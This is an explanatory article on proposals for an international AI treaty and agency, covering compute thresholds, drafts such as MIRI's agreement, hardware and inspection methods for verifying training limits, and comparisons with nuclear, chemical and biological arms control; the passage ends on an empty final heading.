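# Arms control for AI: treaties, verification and an IAEA for AI

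## What would an AI treaty and its agency do?

Arms control for AI is the idea that governments should limit the most advanced AI by treaty, roughly as they have limited nuclear weapons since the 1960s. Its supporters mostly fear superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, because nobody yet knows how to make sure such a system would do what its makers want. Some worry at least as much about terrorists using AI to design a virus, or about a race between the United States and China in which neither side dares to slow down. A treaty would limit what anyone may build, and an international agency would check that countries comply. Governments had not signed such a treaty by December 2026.

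Most of the proposals regulate compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. Compute comes from expensive specialised chips, mostly in large data centres, so inspectors can find and count the chips much more easily than they could track software or ideas. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

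### The nuclear template

The model for the agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which works alongside the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). All but a handful of states have joined the NPT, and every member outside the five recognised nuclear powers has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect its civilian nuclear programme. Each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors measure the material, compare the results with the state's records, and leave seals and cameras so that nobody can move anything unnoticed between visits. If the figures do not match, or a state turns the inspectors away, the case goes to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors, which can refer it to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot enforce anything itself. Sanctions or force need a vote of the Council,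 and any of the five permanent members can veto one.

### The calls of 2023

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer deploys a model. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. The three also suggested that governments might merge the leading projects into one, or agree on a maximum yearly rate of improvement for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies could adopt some of the agency's rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then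 make them law. They did not say where the threshold should lie, or what should happen to a country that refused inspection.

Others made similar calls that spring. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Anka Reuel, an AI governance researcher, had argued for an international AI agency in The Economist in April, and in June the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke favourably of one modelled on the IAEA. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, had already gone much further in a TIME article in March. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or their armies. He wanted states to track every advanced chip sold and to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules.

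OpenAI and Yudkowsky were both interested in inspection, but they disagreed about whether superintelligence should be built. OpenAI wanted to supervise its development. Its leaders thought that stopping it would take something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail. Yudkowsky wanted nobody to build it and accepted that level of surveillance to prevent it. Later plans still divide over whether to supervise development or stop it.

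### Four kinds of institution

An international body could do more than inspect. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) sorted the possible jobs into four model institutions and were fairly frank about what could go wrong with each. The eleven of them worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities.

A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what experts agree on, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. But while the climate panel drew on 14,000 papers for a recent assessment, there was much less research on the risks of advanced AI, which would make it easier for governments to distort the commission's conclusions.

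The Advanced AI Governance Organization is the model closest to the IAEA. It would write safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance, although Ho and colleagues put data centre inspections at the far end of a scale that starts with self-reporting by countries. One difficulty is that international standards take years to write and AI changes in months. Another is that countries need a reason to join. In aviation, states can close their airspace to flights from countries that lack international certification, and they could similarly refuse AI imports from uncertified countries.

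Poorer countries would gain most from a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would buy or build advanced AI and share it, much as the alliance Gavi does with vaccines. But sharing a general-purpose model also spreads its dangers, and many of the intended users lack the infrastructure and training to benefit. The last proposed institution, an AI Safety Project, would bring top researchers together in one place with plenty of compute, like the European particle physics laboratory CERN. It would depend on companies granting access to their most valuable models, and it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build them.

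### One laboratory for the whole world

"CERN for AI" can mean a research centre of this sort, working beside the companies. It can also mean, far more drastically, a single joint project with the exclusive right to do frontier work. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the best-known version in 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium or MAGIC. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches human abilities in all areas.) Only the consortium could develop models above 10^24 FLOP, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025). A draft treaty by Tolga Bilge reserves development above 10^23 FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and forbids it altogether above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, proposes a joint laboratory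 alongside a political council, a scientific commission, a monitoring agency and a body to settle disputes. It sorts models by level of risk instead of FLOP.

The attraction of a monopoly is that it ends the race. With no rival about to overtake it, the joint project could take as long as safety requires. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody outside the project is training above the line. The monopoly would also put the most powerful models in existence under one management, which makes it important who appoints that management. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues later proposed gave no exemption to an international laboratory.

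### Where to draw the line

Among the proposals below, the highest threshold is a million times the lowest. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, borrows from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scholefield and colleagues give its threshold as 10^21 FLOP, and report 10^24 for a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues and 10^25 for the campaign group PauseAI. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* uses 10^27 as an example, along with a cap of 10^20 FLOP per second on running a model.

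The thresholds differ partly because some plans ban training above them while others only demand oversight, but mainly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes. That amount also falls as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Miotti and Wasil would therefore have the member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the threshold.

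### The MIRI agreement

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles and noted the precedents for each. They argue that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, that no other industry would be allowed to impose a risk that large, and that nobody is on track to solve the technical problem in time. They conclude that development should stop, possibly for decades.

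Article I bans superintelligence. It also bans activities that "materially advance" towards it, because nobody can say in advance which step would produce it. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build one, whatever the developer's purpose.

Articles II and IV set the limits. They ban training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or further training an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must open their code and data to review, use only techniques from an approved list, and wait for written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train freely. The agency can make exceptions for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

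This ceiling is low. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the agreement, cites an estimate that by 2025 about thirty models, starting with GPT-4, had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the ceiling. People could keep using these models, but no company could train a successor on that scale.

Inspectors can't enforce a limit on FLOP unless they know where the chips are. Article V gives states 120 days to move every cluster with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, into declared and monitored facilities. The threshold of 16 is based partly on how long an undeclared cluster of that size would take to reach the treaty's limits. At 8-bit precision and half of their peak speed, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP, where the monitored range begins, in about a week, and the ceiling of 10^24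 in two years. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate a data centre of 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. Articles VI and VII extend monitoring to chip factories and to how chips are used, and they require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.

Article VIII restricts research, which is probably the most controversial part of the draft. It covers work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading a training run across many sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research, but argue that a cap on compute alone would stop working within a few years, because the compute needed for a given level of capability has historically fallen threefold each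 year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years, or nine days on those sixteen chips. A major advance in methods would make the cap fail sooner. They cite an estimate that the transformer architecture behind today's language models cut compute needs about sevenfold by itself.

Article IX lets the agency monitor research by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track. They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it.

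### Who inspects, and who acts

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the text on the If Anyone Builds It website, would have created an agency under a fifteen-member council. The council followed the UN pattern, with the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members, and a simple majority could order an inspection. The 2025 agreement instead has an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only when both agree. A Coalition Technical Body runs the inspections and keeps the technical definitions up to date. Its director can tighten a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Other countries may join the agreement without gaining a vote.

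Two members can move faster than fifteen, and no treaty on frontier AI would be worth much without the United States and China. Under Article X, a country that suspects a secret site in another can request a challenge inspection, and inspectors must get in within 24 hours. But the Council has to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory. A formal finding that either had broken the agreement would also need that country's own vote. The real check on undeclared sites in these two countries is therefore their spying on each other, which the agreement protects and encourages.

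Article XII, on "Protective Actions", allows a member state to respond with cyberattacks, seizure of chips or military strikes if there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence. The state should normally try sanctions and the Security Council first, must publish its reasons, and must stop once the threat is gone. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action, but the state need not wait for its permission. The article applies equally to countries that never signed. A member can withdraw on twelve months' notice, but it must give up or disable its large chip clusters, and afterwards it is as liable to attack as any other non-member. IAEA inspectors who find a nuclear breach can only refer it to the Security Council, whereas Article XII leaves the judgement to whichever member state feels threatened.

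### What it would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets through inspections, and surrender the American lead. They estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Giving up a lead that short could still matter if AI can speed up its own development, because the lead might then grow into a decisive one.

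Scher and colleagues also accept that central control of chips and monitoring of researchers could serve an authoritarian government. They answer that the present path is worse, because whoever first controlled a superintelligence, perhaps ten people or fewer, would hold power that nobody could take back. That answer assumes a superintelligence that obeys its makers, which they do not expect on the present path. If it does not obey, they are asking readers to accept some risk of tyranny in exchange for a lower risk of extinction. That trade is defensible for someone who shares their estimate of the danger, but much less so for someone who puts it at one in ten thousand.

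Timing is another weakness, because the agreement mainly controls training and assumes that existing models cannot do much to advance AI research on their own. Scher and colleagues made that judgement in August 2025. They say that once models can do more, a treaty would also have to control how people use them, which would require more invasive inspection.

### Stop now, or stop at a signal

The campaign group ControlAI has a plan with a similar aim. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport (2024), begins with laws and institutions that countries should adopt immediately to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. It then proposes international institutions to stop rivalry between states from undoing those laws. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another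 warning shot. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed a slower timetable instead of a ban. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group aims to delay superintelligence until 2040.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME in November 2024. Countries would sign in advance but halt unsafe training only if AI came too close to escaping human control. Public AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would decide when that point had been reached. A developer could continue training if it showed that the yearly risk of losing control was below a limit such as 0.002%, a figure the article takes from nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues later added a compute threshold to determine which models the institutes would examine, but did not specify a number.

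| | MIRI agreement | *A Narrow Path* | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Entry into force; no warning sign needed | Nothing; countries should act at once | Safety institutes judge the risk of a model above the compute threshold unacceptable |
| What it forbids | Training above 10^24 FLOP, further training above 10^23, and some research | AI that humans cannot control, including superintelligence for 20 years | Further development of that model |
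| Who checks | Coalition Technical Body, plus US and Chinese intelligence | An international oversight system, in the second phase | Safety institutes, with private auditors for security and management |
| Who enforces | Member states, by force as a last resort | Countries through their own laws, then international institutions | Member states |

The conditional treaty asks far less of governments today and would leave most AI alone, but it would be hard to decide when its condition had been met. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that its tests cannot certify a system as safe, and note that results can shift with the wording of a question. A risk of 0.002% a year is a sensible number for a reactor, because engineers have studied reactor failures for decades, but nobody can measure the corresponding number for an AI model. The institutes would have to rely on judgement,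 with a great deal of money and national pride at stake. MIRI's draft avoids that judgement by stopping everyone well before the danger point, wherever it is, so it would also halt a lot of training that might have been harmless.

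## How could inspectors check that states keep an AI treaty?

A government that stops training at a treaty's limit wants to know that its rivals have stopped too. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for starting verification with the chips. Chips are detectable, because a big training run needs thousands of them in a building that draws a lot of power. They are excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. They are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up how fast they run. And very few companies can make them.

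Data and algorithms do much worse on these tests. Anyone can copy a published algorithm for free, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. But monitoring chips is a better way to catch people building a dangerous model than people using one, because a finished model runs on far fewer chips than it took to train, and thieves can copy it.

AI chips have few suppliers now, but that could change with the market. In 2024 TSMC of Taiwan made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands could supply. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes much the same market. TSMC still makes almost all advanced logic chips and has no rival of similar scale in packaging them. ASML still has no competitor, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that the chips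 need. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work for the Existential Risk Observatory, think a secret factory for frontier chips will remain infeasible in the coming years.

### How many chips a forbidden run needs

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, but chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip gets through about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP then needs about 29,000 chips, and a run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI agreement, about 290. (At the faster 8-bit rate used earlier for sixteen chips, the numbers would be about 11,600 and 116.)

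Looking for 29,000 H100s is very different from looking for 290. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, the larger group would draw roughly 29 megawatts, while the smaller would fit in three shipping containers.

### Shavit's scheme

Inspectors who find the chips still can't tell what they are being used for, because the same hardware can train a permitted model or a forbidden one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model, sets out a four-step method for checking how chips are used. Much of the later research builds on it.

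1. A large model is too big for one chip, so during training each chip holds a piece of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At random moments the chip's built-in software saves a copy of its piece. It also records a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the copy. The timing is random so that the owner cannot swap in fake weights beforehand.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings and a series of saved versions of the model.
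3. Inspectors pick chips at random, examine them for tampering and read the hashes. The owner has to produce the weights behind each hash and a transcript that accounts for them. Inspectors then repeat a few short stretches of the training, starting from one saved version and checking that they arrive close to the next.
4. Governments track every chip from the factory to its owner, so that inspectors know which chips to pick from.

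A genuine transcript would show inspectors how much compute the run used and what data went into it, and would let them test the resulting model. But it is hard to confirm that a transcript is genuine. Researchers had fooled early versions of the re-running test by 2023, and Shavit left a provably secure version as an open problem. One advantage for inspectors is that the owner must commit to a transcript without knowing which tests the inspectors will run.

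Companies and governments will also object that weights and training data are among their most valuable secrets. Shavit proposes that the owner at first hand over only hashes. The real files would later go into a "trusted cluster", a set of computers with no outside connection that both sides have vetted, and only the verdict would come out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how two rivals might share such a cluster. The inspecting side would supply and guard the machines, and the inspected side would control everything that leaves the room. This seems reasonable in principle, but the paper lists building such clusters as work still to be done.

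### How many chips to check

Suppose 1% of the chips on the register are being used for a forbidden run. The chance that a random sample of *n* chips includes none of them is 0.99^*n*. For a 90% chance of including at least one, 0.99^*n* must fall to 0.1, which takes about 230 chips. The sample size is practically the same whether the register lists 100,000 chips or 10 million. Shavit adds a small correction because a chip used for the run may not have saved a snapshot. With one snapshot every ten days on average and monthly inspections, about 5% of the chips in the run would have none, and the sample rises to about 240.

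One per cent is too high a share to assume for a worldwide register. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The 29,000 chips used in a 10^26 run are 0.14% of those, so inspectors would have to check about 1,600 chips. The 290 chips used in a 10^24 run are only 0.0014%, so inspectors would have to check about 160,000.

Shavit estimated how many inspectors it would take to enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP on training runs, assuming 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run that broke the limit within a month of its end would take 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector did 1,000 checks a year, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would require ten times as many. Shavit's guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot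 taken before a run exceeds the limit doesn't show a violation.

### Chips that nobody declared

This arithmetic assumes that the chips used to break the treaty are on the register. If they aren't, inspectors won't find them however many registered chips they check. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory, which is practical because there are few suppliers. The chips already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to their owners. They think much of the rest is traceable too, but that something like a million chips would remain unaccounted for. If one government somehow held all of those, and they were as fast as H100s, it could carry out more than thirty runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.

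Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, because the cooling towers look out of place on such small buildings. At 1,000 chips the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a hotel's, and at 100 nothing distinctive is visible. They draw the 10-megawatt figure from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may well do better. But the figure applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide, and they cannot rule out that a government could conceal clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

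A secret training run of 10^26 FLOP would be possible but hard to hide, whereas satellites would almost certainly miss one of 10^24 FLOP. A cheating state could also split a large run among several small sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore advise governments to focus on tracking chips rather than rely on finding secret buildings.

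Inspectors may learn more from people than from satellites. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini, and any of them might talk to an inspector. But a government could keep a secret project smaller and watch its staff closely. Such a project will also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

### Checks built into the hardware

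Visiting data centres is slow, and governments dislike foreign inspectors. Hardware-enabled mechanisms could replace some visits. These are functions built into or attached to a chip that report or limit its use.

Some of the technology needed for verification is already on the market. "Secure boot" makes a chip start only with approved software. "Confidential Computing" lets two parties run an agreed program on private data without showing each other the data. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. But a chip's owner has unlimited physical access to it, and under a treaty these protections would have to withstand owners with the resources of a state. Baker and colleagues point out that individual researchers on small budgets have repeatedly defeated the security features of leading chip companies. Manufacturers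 usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would avoid some of this by leaving the AI chip itself unchanged. Engineers would put a small secure processor beside it and seal both in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone breaks in. The processor could compare the AI chip's work with what the owner declared, control which other chips it exchanges data with, or stop it when a licence expires. Because the processor can be slow and simple, rival governments would find it easier to vet than a whole AI chip, and technicians could fit it to chips already in use. FlexHEG was still a design when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and in 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten described the proposals for controlling known chips as unfinished. A country would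 also worry that a foreign power might use the processor to switch off its data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

Scher and Thiergart also favour a cruder method, which uses existing network equipment and keeps inspectors away from the owner's code. Technicians would wire chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. A group could still answer users' questions in text, but its outside links would be too slow to share the updates that a large training run needs. It might also no longer be able to handle images or video.

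Other researchers are trying to tell from the outside what chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power use alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines finer detail in the current a chip draws, using measurements from an Nvidia H200. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data entering or leaving a cluster. Both methods apply only to chips inspectors already know about.

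### Locating a chip by signal delay

Checks on a chip's location are further along. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from less than 150 km away. Several servers can narrow the area down. As *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains, congestion and indirect routes also add delay. A slow reply therefore does not prove that the chip is far away.

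*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100 and that Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. It estimates that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is trivial for the industry. The method works only when a chip is running and connected, so it cannot track chips in transit or find ones that their owners keep offline.

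*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a trial with a rented cloud chip. Of the 169 measuring stations that responded, one gave a time that was physically impossible for its registered location. The software discarded that time because it was inconsistent with the others.

The secret key is a more serious worry, since someone who extracted it could make another machine answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried to replace the key with tiny manufacturing differences between chips. On 24 H200s, they ran a program whose results depend on these differences, and matched the results to the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better of two runs raised that to 100%. But each run lasted about 2.9 seconds, and a variation of one part in a thousand in that time would throw off the distance estimate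 by more than 400 km. They call the method a proof of concept and say it needs tests on many more chips, at different temperatures and against people trying to fake the answer.

### How long it would take

Two surveys published in 2025 assess how far governments could rely on these mechanisms, and how soon. Scher and Thiergart, who finished theirs in November 2024, reviewed the literature, talked to experts and estimated how long each mechanism would take to prepare. They assumed a cheating state would spend billions of dollars on evasion. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and adapted a framework from the IAEA. They looked for ways around each mechanism, then grouped the sturdier ones into six layers, each of which could verify an agreement alone if fully developed. Three layers are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure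 things like power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

| Mechanism | Stage in 2026 | Preparation time estimated by Scher and Thiergart in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | In use for export checks | Under 1 year |
| Location by signal delay | Prototype; Nvidia product in development | 2–4 years |
| FlexHEG beside the chip | Design | 1–2 years, plus a year to produce and fit |
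| FlexHEG inside the chip | Design | 3–5 years |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could use the three personnel layers with little preparation, but that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers solve much of a list of open problems. The list includes building tamper-proof enclosures, detecting fake training records and confirming that a finished chip matches its published design. Scher and Thiergart worry more about disguised workloads and about training spread over many sites. Both surveys leave open which rule would keep the world safe.

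Scher and Thiergart are nonetheless fairly hopeful, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors who live at a data centre, count the chips and watch them on camera do not need a flexHEG. They can still be fooled. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that chip smugglers had set up dummy servers for an inspection, so Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines work. A treaty signed soon would have to rely on such access, and governments would have to concede far more to allow it than to accept a sealed device.

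A high limit would also be much easier to verify than a low one. Baker and colleagues designed their layers to catch projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A run of 10^24 FLOP on 290 chips is smaller than that, so even if all six layers worked, they might not catch a breach of the MIRI ceiling. To enforce that ceiling, inspectors would have to account for nearly every chip in the world, down to groups of a few hundred.

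## How far does the comparison with nuclear weapons hold?

The IAEA has accounted for uranium and plutonium fairly well since the 1970s. Supporters of an AI treaty rely heavily on that record to argue that accounting for nearly every AI chip in the world is less hopeless than it sounds. But some other weapons treaties did much worse than the IAEA, which itself missed several secret weapons programmes.

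### The Baruch Plan and the NPT

In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected it and tested its first bomb in 1949.

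*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviets saw the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

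If rivals will sign a treaty only once both have the weapon, and superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics fear, a treaty to ban it will come too late. China might also repeat the Soviet objection. The MIRI agreement lets existing models keep running but bans their successors, so China could complain that it freezes an American lead, even one of about six months.

The NPT has held up better than many people expected. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) cites a count of seven member states that tried to get nuclear weapons, none of which succeeded while still in the treaty.

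Early inspections covered only the sites a state declared, partly because negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would find any others. Iraq hid its programme in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, and nobody outside knew how close it had come to a bomb until it lost the Gulf War in 1991. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities that inspectors missed. Most states have since accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors into many more places, often at 24 hours' notice. Baker found no major failure under the protocol, but few states have tested it, and a programme that stayed secret would not appear in the record.

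Inspectors' first measurements in North Korea showed that the country had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. A decade of diplomacy failed, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI agency could count chips perfectly and still fail in the same way if no government was prepared to act on what it found.

### Inspections between enemies

The first US-Soviet arms agreements, in 1972, relied on satellites for verification because the Soviets thought inspectors would be spies. Fifteen years later the two countries signed the INF Treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles and let inspectors into each other's bases and factories. The two sides carried out about 850 inspections (Glaser, 2024, *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification*). At the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, the Americans used an industrial X-ray machine to confirm that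 the plant was making only a permitted type of missile. Under New START, a later treaty on long-range weapons, crews opened the front of a missile but put soft covers over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design.

The only serious allegation of secret cheating under these inspection treaties came 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, when the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. The United States later withdrew from the treaty.

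Unlike missiles, most chemicals have civilian uses, as AI chips do. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sends inspectors into private factories that make ordinary products. About 100 international officials do this work, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre in Uppsala, while the IAEA carries out some 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The convention's inspectors watched the destruction of every declared stockpile, which was completed in 2023. But Syria, which joined in 2013, kept some weapons back, and investigators later blamed its air force for attacks with sarin and chlorine. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but none did in the convention's first 25 years, which is a bad sign for the challenge inspections in the MIRI draft.

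The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed bad meat. Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose company secrets without catching cheats. A laboratory can make vaccines and weapons with much the same equipment, so inspectors may be unable to tell which it is making. An AI treaty that tried to inspect software would have a similar problem.

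### What Baker concludes

Baker thinks that, with enough preparation, verifying a treaty on large training runs would pose no worse problems than nuclear inspectors have already handled. Companies will worry about their secrets, but states have accepted cameras and inspectors near sensitive centrifuge designs. By Baker's rough calculations, inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

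The conclusion applies only to training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, with the checks built into the chips themselves. It does not address whether governments would want such a treaty. Baker also expects governments to accept less expense and intrusion for AI than they did for nuclear weapons, at least while they give AI's dangers a low priority.

As preparation, Baker calls on engineers to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's data, and on governments to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they can extend quickly. The IAEA grew in this way. It began with research reactors, moved on to all declared nuclear facilities, and started looking for secret ones after Iraq's secret weapons programme came to light. Changes that needed only a majority vote came fairly fast, while those that each country had to ratify took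 years longer.

Much of that engineering was still unfinished two years later, and Baker's optimism does not extend to a ceiling as low as MIRI's.

### Chips are not uranium

Chips and enriched uranium are both hard to make, and inspectors can count or weigh them. But uranium is easier to detect. Centrifuges scatter particles that inspectors can collect, and a worldwide network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, whereas chips leave no such traces. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also stays about the same (the IAEA's benchmark is 25 kg of uranium-235), while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling.

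Both technologies have civilian uses, but nuclear inspectors can usually distinguish civilian from military use. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, while a bomb typically needs about 90%. With AI, the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, and the same model may help one user study biology and another design a virus.

Private companies do most frontier AI work, while governments ran the early nuclear programmes. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes international organisations as often badly suited to private participation, and sometimes strongly opposed to it. This difference is probably the weakest of the objections to the comparison, because the IAEA already inspects privately owned power stations. The nuclear powers volunteered their commercial plants for inspection to reassure countries that feared their industries would be at a disadvantage.

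Unlike a nuclear weapon, an AI model can be duplicated by copying its weights. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on as many machines as they can find and pass it on to others. Inspectors who arrive after training has finished may therefore be too late, even if they seize every chip.

AI's economic value makes it harder to persuade states to accept a treaty. Under the NPT, states gave up nuclear weapons and got help with civilian nuclear power in return. "Chips for Peace", a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that Hatz describes, would similarly share the benefits of AI with countries that accept limits. But under a ban on frontier training, nobody could build the commercial product either, so there would be no such model to share.

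Governments had seen what an atomic bomb could do before they negotiated over it. People still disagree about the dangers of AI, and a model's dangerous ability may go unnoticed until somebody uses it. But even after Hiroshima, governments failed to agree on the Baruch Plan. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss could bring rivals together quickly, as they think the Cuban Missile Crisis did.

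Ian Stewart, a non-proliferation specialist, made one of the strongest published cases against an IAEA for AI in 2023. In Hatz's summary, Stewart argues that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private groups do much of the research. Other critics add that software changes faster than institutions can, and that the IAEA has trouble enforcing its own rules. Baker replies that inspectors can track chips instead of software. Hatz argues that the analogy is useful even where it fails, because policymakers can learn from it what not to copy. That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but not to found an agency. The case for an agency depends on Baker's reply, which holds only as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of chips.

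### A limit that loosens every year

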